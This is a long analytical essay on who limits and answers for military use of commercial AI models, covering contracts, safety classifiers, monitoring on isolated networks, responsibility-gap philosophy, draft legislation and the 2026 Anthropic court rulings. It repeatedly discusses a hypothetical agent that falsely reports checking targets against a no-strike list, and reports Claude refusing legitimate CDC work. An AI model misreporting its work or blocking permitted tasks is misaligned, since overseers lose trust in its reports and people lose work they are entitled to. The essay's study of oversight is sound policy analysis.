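A contract can, however, cover matters that filters cannot detect, such as the purpose of a request and what the user does with the answer. Its weak points are its wording and its remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, quotes former Pentagon official Brad Carson arguing, in the role of an "evil" government lawyer, that searching purchased data is not technically "surveillance". OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the department broke the agreement, but that would come too late for anyone already harmed.

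A safety stack checks users' requests and the model's answers. It could flag an account that asks for profiles of thousands of people in Ohio, or block the request at once. But OpenAI is too confident when it says that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. An analyst could paste in a table of phone locations, with names and map references replaced by numbers, and ask which phones travelled together. The request would look the same whether the phones were in Ohio or Iran. A classifier also cannot detect the legal authority for the search or what the analyst does next, although the cleared OpenAI engineers who work alongside the military might learn some of this by asking.

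OpenAI also relies on running its models only in the cloud. It says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on an "edge" device, such as a drone's own computer. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought this restriction made no difference because its own models would run in the cloud in any case. A cloud model could presumably still choose targets for a drone with a working radio link.

Monitoring can catch a model misbehaving during a permitted use, which matters a great deal for alignment failures. In the case of the agent that claimed to have checked two hundred targets against the no-strike list, software that compared its report with a log of its database queries would find that half the checks never took place. A ban on autonomous weapons or surveillance would not help, because the officer did nothing that either ban covers. However, OpenAI has described its classifiers as a check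 on its red lines, which is different from checking whether the model reports its own work truthfully.

### Classified and disconnected networks

A developer can run its own safeguards in a classified cloud if the government admits its software and cleared staff. OpenAI's contract of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, allows the company's engineers to work with combatant commands and has a section headed "System Oversight". The government blacked out the whole section, so outsiders cannot tell who sees an alert or who can overrule a block. The Intercept (2026) had already warned readers in March not to expect proof of OpenAI's claims. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, which may have one.

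A developer cannot monitor its model live on a network with no outside connection, and the operator controls any classifiers the developer supplies. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* adds that isolation protects secrets and reduces tampering but can also limit a supplier's ability to fix bugs or correct harmful behaviour. The only limits certain to remain are the model's trained refusals and the contract. In March thezvi reported that Claude Gov's classifiers could refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. The undisputed facts in the later California court order contradict this and are better evidence.

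Even a developer that runs the safety stack may not be free to choose what it blocks. thezvi writes that the two sides in the Anthropic talks argued over wording because they believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design a stack that refuses lawful requests. He does not vouch for that reading. The Intercept found two documents in which the department asked OpenAI to minimise refusals. The department and OpenAI said these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such term. Under Trump's June memorandum, a stricter classifier might also count as a material change that needs the government's approval.

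### Objections to company limits

OpenAI concedes the democratic objection by describing itself as "not elected" in its principles. Defenders of company limits reply that declining work is different from governing, because the government remains free to find another supplier. Amodei similarly said that the department could choose other contractors and that Anthropic would help it move to one without disrupting operations.

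That works when another supplier is ready, and in early 2026 none was. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* cites an estimate that removing Claude would take at least three months, and it took about seven. The department has more suppliers now, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they have roughly the same two bans. If all three interpreted the bans the same way and enforced them strictly, the department would have few other suppliers to turn to, and three companies would in effect be setting policy. The printer's reply is also fairer to the customer when the supplier states its limits before anyone depends on the product. Anthropic can claim it did this for its two bans, since Amodei says neither use was ever in its contracts with the department.

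The history of these policies supports the complaint that company limits follow commercial interest. OpenAI, Meta and Google all relaxed their rules within about thirteen months, and by July 2025 OpenAI and Google had Pentagon contracts. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that those contracts cast doubt on the red lines the companies later announced, because the companies had already agreed to work on "autonomous systems". That phrase covers much besides weapons, and the companies have other reasons for serving the military. OpenAI cites the danger of authoritarian states having AI that democracies lack. The complaint does not fit Anthropic well, because the company lost a large customer over its two bans, though it had conceded nearly everything else.

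Still, a policy that a company can change at will, for whatever reason, is a weak check on an army. The department's internal policies have the same weakness, and OpenAI supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Commanders worry most about a limit that takes effect during an operation. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, denied in a court filing that the company could switch Claude off. But Claude could still refuse a request without being switched off. According to thezvi, nobody had complained by March that Claude Gov refused something it should have accepted, but complaints about a classified system might never become public.

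A classifier that can stop misuse can also block a legitimate request and interrupt a mission, which a written promise cannot do. One compromise is to flag suspicious requests for later review instead of blocking them. This suits surveillance fairly well, because compiling files on thousands of people takes time and a reviewer might stop it the next day. For weapons, review comes too late if the weapon has already fired. Blocking would therefore prevent the most harm when weapons are involved, but a mistaken block could also lead to the most deaths there.

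### Whether control brings responsibility

OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) says the company does not oversee the government and should not. This is compatible with its promise to check its own red lines, since enforcing a contract is a narrower task than judging whether officials obey the law. But if OpenAI's classifiers flagged a domestic surveillance programme and its staff did nothing, they would deserve blame, even if the company had repeatedly said that oversight belongs to others. This responsibility extends only as far as the company's control, so a veto over surveillance would not make OpenAI answerable for an officer who misreads a list of targets.

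If a company can be blamed for what it sees when monitoring how its model is used, a cautious company may prefer not to monitor, and an isolated network gives it an excuse. OpenAI's principles partly address this by stating that the company should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". The overseer could be a government official with access to the logs. OpenAI also plans to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine a model's inputs, outputs and actions while the reviewing institution keeps the evidence. By this standard, a developer should answer for the decision to supply a model to a place where nobody can check it.

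Giving up control relieves a developer of blame for misuse it had no means of discovering. But the developer still trained the model, so a tendency to report unfinished work as finished is the developer's doing, whether the model runs on the developer's servers or on a sealed military network. The developer can also learn of faults after delivery. If Anthropic found such a fault through its commercial customers and had reason to think the military version shared it, it could not patch the deployed copy, but it could tell the department. Meta could publish a warning about Llama, though it would not know who would read it.

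Usage policies tend to shift responsibility to the user. For advice in fields such as medicine and law, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review Claude's output and makes that person responsible for its accuracy. This is reasonable when the reviewer can spot errors, but the officer who received the false report on the no-strike list could have spotted the error only by checking the targets again.

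## The view that law, not contracts or company policy, must assign responsibility

The Pentagon and its AI suppliers disagree about who should limit military use of AI, but both have tried to settle the matter by contract. Some lawyers, legislators and civil-liberties groups want Congress and the courts, rather than the Pentagon or its suppliers, to decide whether a model may help choose targets or search purchased data about Americans. Their case against relying on contracts is strong, but American legislators have so far written far more about how officers may use AI than about its makers' obligations.

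### Why a contract makes a weak rule

Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, makes the fullest criticism in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The paper describes an American drift towards "regulation by contract", in which separate deals between the government and each vendor set the rules for military AI. Unlike a statute, which Congress debates in public and which binds everyone it covers, a contract binds only its signatories, who can keep it secret and rewrite it when they like.

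OpenAI's agreement with the department shows how easily the terms can change. The two sides negotiated it in a few days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced amendments on X by 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Under one amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The new wording may well be better than the old, but no court, regulator or committee reviewed it. Tillipman also worries about the word "intentionally". If an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer includes profiles of forty Americans, the department could say that it did not intend to surveil them.

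A supplier that objects has poor remedies. Under the ordinary purchasing rules, a contractor in a dispute with the government usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Many AI deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form outside those rules that gives a supplier only the dispute rights it negotiated. If an integrator delivers the model, the developer's restrictions may be in a separate commercial agreement with the integrator. A supplier may also be unable to withdraw. According to the Washington Post, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement. Nobody tested that threat, because the government ended the relationship first.

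These deals can also affect people far from the armed forces. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is the federal government's largest technology buyer, so its contract terms can become general rules. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since proposed a clause that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies. Claude's refusals at the CDC might have breached a contract with that clause.

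Contract negotiations between an AI company and the government exclude other people who bear the consequences, such as those whose phone records an agency searches and families living beside a target. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* says that the quarrel, without the rhetoric, resembles a procurement disagreement. Buyers and sellers negotiate terms all the time, but that would be enough here only if they alone bore the consequences.

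Tillipman's criticism is about permitted uses, and it is weaker when applied to defects. A contract can specify the model version, the tests it must pass and how quickly the developer must report a newly discovered fault. Congress would struggle to write such detail into a statute for a product that changes every few months. But it could require every military AI contract to include a duty to disclose known faults, and leave the details to the parties.

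Statutes also depend on officials to interpret them. In the brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that agencies exploit gaps in privacy law and read constitutional protections narrowly, and that the means of enforcing existing protections are weak. The groups therefore defended Anthropic's campaign for limits. Someone can consistently want Congress to make the rules and still prefer a company's promise to no limits until it does.

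### What legislators have asked for

Members of Congress have had trouble even finding out what the contracts contain. On 6 July the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth asking him to provide, by 20 July, the full terms of the May agreements with eight AI companies. She asked whether all eight had the same terms and whether these allowed incidental surveillance. She also asked how the department checks targeting information that AI produces, how it compares the accuracy of competing models, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

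None of her ten questions is about who would be responsible if a model failed. The omission may not matter much, since the full contracts would presumably show what each supplier had promised about defects. But it is typical of legislators, who have concentrated on what the department might do with a working model.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress legislates on military AI mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that it almost always passes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. Many speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to write standards or report to Congress.

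The provision most relevant to reliability creates a team to assess the models the department uses. The team must finish a common assessment framework, including performance standards and testing procedures, by June 2027, and assess all major systems by January 2028. Developers will have replaced most of today's models by then. Congress set no minimum level of performance. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, which would exclude a specialised targeting tool used by three hundred people. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than the threshold.

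Another provision does cover suppliers. The department must develop security standards against dangers such as insider threats and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. It must then apply them, through its procurement rules or something similar, to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Congress told the department to weigh the security benefits against how much the standards would slow development. The standards could make a developer answer for leaving its model open to sabotage, but not for its own training having taught the model to report checks it had not made.

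### The proposals for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June with a draft that would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

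Most of this language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and it also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted to guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text but also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

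When a model fails, the record-keeping rule may matter more than the phrase about responsibility. The draft would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators could use the data to tell an integration error from a fault in the model. The logic will be harder to record, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. The draft also gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds.

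The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the department, which would have a year to update its policy, but it is more exact about responsibility. Basumallik and colleagues quote its requirement for procedures to identify the "human commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. With those procedures, an investigator would at least know whom to question. A section list from the House Armed Services Committee also includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, alongside a framework for deploying models rapidly.

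Surveillance gets less attention, although the legal gap there is easier to see. Several Democrats offered bills with more specific protections for Americans, but the Senate committee adopted weaker protections. Congress has therefore done less about surveillance, the half of Anthropic's case that did not depend on how reliable Claude was.

Neither committee's text is law, so their AI provisions are best read as proposals. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still asking for robust limits in the final act. A version dated 8 December, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on deputy directors for the testing office and the availability of its annual reports. The next day, Anadolu Agency's *US lawmakers set to drop controversial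 Israel defense integration plan* reported that negotiators were still expected to remove other measures.

### Whether there is anyone to hold responsible

A law that assigns responsibility has to name someone, but when a learning machine causes harm, some philosophers think there may be no one who deserves to be held responsible. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the usual condition that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it behaves. The maker of an ordinary machine fixes its behaviour and describes it in a manual, so an operator who follows the manual knows what to expect. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. If it causes harm, blaming either of them may be unfair.

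Matthias's argument only partly fits frontier models. A deployed copy of Claude Gov does not keep learning, but its developer still could not have listed its behaviour in advance, because that behaviour came from training, not from an engineer's instructions. The developer can test the model and notice patterns, so it has more control than Matthias allows but less than a missile maker has.

Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. He argued that none of three candidates could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could choose wrongly. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander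 to control fully but too immature to bear full responsibility. He held that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

When a planning cell uses language models, a person usually still approves the result, so Sparrow's gap closes on paper. But in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the system and the organisations behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the blame went to the pilots, though years of automated flying had given them little practice for that situation. A staff officer who signs off on two hundred targets on an AI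 agent's assurance is in a comparable position.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015) offer the main reply in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They propose that a sufficiently senior person accept responsibility before deployment for whatever the machine does, even if nobody could later trace the harm to that person's actions. If no one will accept responsibility, the machine is not deployed. Navies already do something similar, since a captain can lose command of a ship that runs aground while the captain is asleep.

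Having someone sign a form works well for accountability but less well for moral blame, because signing does not tell the signer about a hidden fault. Still, a person who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system may deserve blame for that choice, even without foreseeing the particular accident. Who signs also matters, because the House committee's wording, "commanders or operators", would let the department name a captain who was ordered to use the tool instead of the official who waived its tests.

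Advance acceptance also leaves the developer out. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2016) comes closer to including it. The paper argues that the moral test for an autonomous weapon is whether it distributes risk fairly, and that governments therefore have a duty to regulate how companies design and make such weapons. People accept a small risk that a bridge will collapse if the engineers met a proper standard. Congress has ordered the department to write the standard for frontier models, but has not said how much failure is too much. Congress could set limits by task and penalise a developer that hid test results showing its model exceeded them, which existing liability rules would not necessarily do.

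### Keeping commercial models out of targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) would have armed forces avoid part of the problem by not using commercial models. In *Mind the Gap*, they criticise policymakers for concentrating on whether AI might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon while armed forces were already using it for intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They argue that developers train commercial models on personal data, which can then help anyone with access to the model, including an enemy, to find and track people. They also argue that the models give attackers new ways into military systems, for instance by planting corrupted material where a developer will collect it for training. They conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI and personal data from commercial models.

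Separating military AI from commercial models would make it easier to assign responsibility for failures, because investigators could judge a purpose-built model against its specification, as they would a missile. The contractor would also know where the training data came from. Purpose-built systems can still make errors, such as misidentifying a vehicle.

The military answers that commercial AI improves the speed and quality of decisions. Michael says the department's new agreements will help it "achieve absolute decision superiority", and Hegseth, in his strategy, treats delay as the greater danger. Officials can add that people approve the strikes, that tired analysts also make mistakes, and that closed networks keep attackers out. Closed networks address only part of the security argument, because they do not remove anything an attacker planted before delivery. Comparing the models with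 tired analysts is fair, but it requires published error rates for both, and the department has not given Warren or the public a way to make the comparison.

Excluding commercial models would now mean withdrawing tools already in use. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, inside Maven, was proposing targets in the Iran campaign. A narrower rule might be easier to adopt. It would let commercial models summarise documents and help with logistics, but bar them from nominating or ranking targets until independent testers had measured how they fail. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because a summary can influence a target list as surely as a ranking does.

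### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Their expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In 2019 the states endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. They said this should apply across a weapon's whole life cycle, which would include its development. The principle is not binding, and it sets no specific duties for companies that train general-purpose models. The group's latest mandate required it to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026.

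The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, cover more than weapons. Governments met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in February 2026. Their declarations are voluntary, and Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit endorsed its text. The United States and China did not endorse it.

The United States and China made their own statements in November, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that, according to the US Treasury secretary, both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Even a written version would have concerned the officer using the model, not the company that trained it. None of these efforts places a binding duty on suppliers, so any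 such duty will have to come from national law.

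## Whether a developer may refuse military uses: the Anthropic rulings of 2026

Until Congress sets duties for AI suppliers, judges have to apply older laws written for other purposes. In 2026, two American courts used such laws to decide whether the government may penalise a developer for limiting what the armed forces do with its model. Both cases arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, and the courts reached opposite results within a month of each other.

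### From negotiation to blacklisting

The talks began in autumn 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote in January that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's operational expertise.

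Hegseth, whose January strategy had made "any lawful use" a standard term, met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's term. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

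Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate the company. He added that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that Hegseth had far exceeded his statutory authority, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported the ban.

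The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed the company about its latest contract draft and said, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth had used two laws at once. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 act on the security of federal technology purchases. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under section 4713, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in California.

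The early decisions differed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban, the boycott and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

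### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She did so without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the most important facts.

The most important of those facts was that Anthropic can neither control a deployed copy of Claude nor see what the department asks it. The company had said so in sworn statements, and the government offered no evidence against them. This refuted Michael's warning about interference in the middle of an operation and his fear that a deployed copy could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data.

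The government's explanation of the danger then changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that Anthropic might instead supply a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that many defence software vendors could hide something harmful in an update if they wanted to. She thought Anthropic differed only in that it had questioned the department and publicly explained its refusal.

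Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration, he traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department there to call them for permission if it needed an exception to a ban. This is probably the exchange he described in his interview, in the story about a hypersonic missile. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

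On the First Amendment, which protects speech from government punishment, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government argued that a contract negotiation is not protected speech. Lin replied that the limits on government use of AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in a negotiation. Her evidence of motive came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The memorandum is more damaging than the post because it was supposed to contain the security case.

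The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin thought it had not shown this. The department had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos.

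The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something important. Lin held that the government gave Anthropic neither before damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work. She found no emergency, since the department decides when to install a new version of Claude. This part of her ruling is hard to fault, because Michael had misunderstood how Claude works and Anthropic could have corrected him in a letter.

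Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which concerns what "an adversary" might do to "sabotage" or "subvert" a system. She read this as covering hidden attacks, not a contract term that a company defends in public. Hegseth also broke procedure. Department rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The law also requires the secretary to find that no milder measure would work, and Lin saw no sign that anyone had considered one. Ordinary procurement rules already let agencies bar a company from contracts and from most subcontracts above $45,000.

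Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully, and she rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also had no authority over the other designation. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) noted in *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* that it was still in effect.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. He started from the fact that Anthropic puts some of its restrictions into the model, which had mattered little in California. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of principles, including respect for privacy and political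 freedom. A model with that training might refuse a surveillance task even if no contract prohibited it. On this reasoning it didn't matter that Anthropic could not switch Claude off, because the restrictions would already be inside the copy it delivered.

The majority added that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The documented example is the refusals at the CDC. They show that Claude's safeguards can block legitimate official work, but they are weak evidence about Claude Gov because the CDC was using the commercial model.

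The judges also disagreed about the raid that captured Maduro. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about Claude's role had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. According to Lin, the record did not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. An officer might still have worried after that assurance, but the evidence for a real dispute looks weak.

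Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This account comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site that quotes the opinion at length. The majority's concern has some merit, because a refusal that appears only in a rare combat situation could go undetected in the department's tests of a new version, but this is true of every developer's models.

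The majority also accepted the process the department had followed. It found that Hegseth did not have to examine every use of Claude by every prime contractor before choosing "a clean break". He had skipped the advance notice that section 4713 normally requires by declaring an urgent national security interest. The majority called any error harmless because the department sent its reasons on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider. It also held that the need for speed satisfied the Constitution's due process requirement. Anthropic did get to respond, but Hegseth had already announced publicly on 27 February that his decision was final.

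### Refusing a term and speaking about it

On free speech, the two courts considered nearly the same events. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that excluding the company was a serious penalty, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. In the passages that Reason reprinted, he observed that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and that the department had still given it a $200 million contract in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, and Katsas wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual."

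The timeline partly supports Katsas, because officials could have punished Anthropic for its opinions earlier if they had wanted to. But Amodei turned down the term in a public statement on 26 February, so the dates alone cannot show whether the refusal or the speech provoked the government. According to Michael's memorandum, both increased the risk, first when Anthropic insisted on its terms and then when it went to the press.

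The judges disagreed partly about who had the burden of proof. Once Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, she required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, while Katsas expected Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The judges were also reviewing different penalties. A contract dispute explains fairly well why the department would remove Claude from its own systems, but not why the government would cut off agencies with no role in defence or order the Army's boot supplier to stop using Claude.

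### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented based on her reading of the statute and did not decide the free speech claim. She had signalled her doubts at the hearing in May, saying, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority gave "manipulate" a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task manipulates it to deny a function. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but thought the definition "turns on what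 Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words before it in the list. People who sabotage a product or maliciously alter it act in secret and mean harm, so she took the whole list to describe deliberate subversion by deception. She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

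Henderson's reading fits the word "otherwise", which suggests that manipulation belongs with the acts listed before it. The majority can reply that the same list includes "extract data", which a company can do openly and without malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports Henderson with what members of Congress said about the threats they had in mind, rather than with dictionary definitions. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, objects that the majority has turned a defence against foreign espionage into a means of pressing suppliers to accept contract terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) cites Henderson's point that, under the majority's reading, an enforceable restriction that the department thinks unreasonable amounts to certain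 manipulation, not just a risk of it.

Under the majority's reading, a developer also gains no advantage by being open about its restrictions. A company that publishes its restrictions and one that hides them would both count as supply chain risks, although the military can plan around published restrictions.

### How far the wording explains the results

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
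|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the system | surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
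| Result for Anthropic | Lin cancelled the designation | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Differences in wording explain much of the split over what counts as a supply chain risk. An American company in a contract dispute is hard to describe as an "adversary", but it is certainly a "person". "Subvert" also suggests bad faith more strongly than "manipulate" does. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so both courts could be right on this point.

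The courts also disagreed on issues that do not depend on the definitions. Both statutes let the secretary act only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lin wanted evidence that someone had looked for them, while the majority accepted that looking would take too long. On the constitutional questions, the courts differed mainly over how readily judges should accept the department's account of its motives and of the urgency. The majority said that national security judgments call for more deference. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference, but not when its own statements and conduct contradict the danger it describes.

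### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the company's four arguments. Anthropic says the majority's reading of the statute gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the lack of advance notice was not harmless. It also says that the court's precedents give alleged foreign terrorist organisations more procedural protection than Anthropic received, and that the majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's words about the company's "ideology".

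The argument about terrorist organisations may be the hardest for the court to dismiss. Lin had relied on the same line of D.C. Circuit decisions, including one from August in which the court required advance notice for a company the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when Morse was writing on 20 November.

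The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment. According to WIRED, both disputes could take years to resolve.

At the start of December 2026, Lin's judgment protected Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the section 4713 designation still kept Claude out of the department's supply chain. That exclusion covers subcontractors as well as the department's own purchases. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports advice from the law firm Blank Rome that contractors should consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Even without the boycott, a cautious contractor may decide that keeping Claude for its civilian work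 is not worth the trouble.

### What a supplier may refuse

A developer can still decline to sell a model for uses it objects to. Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so nobody knows whether he could have forced the company to supply Claude without those restrictions. The department can also stop buying from a developer whose terms it dislikes, which Anthropic never disputed.

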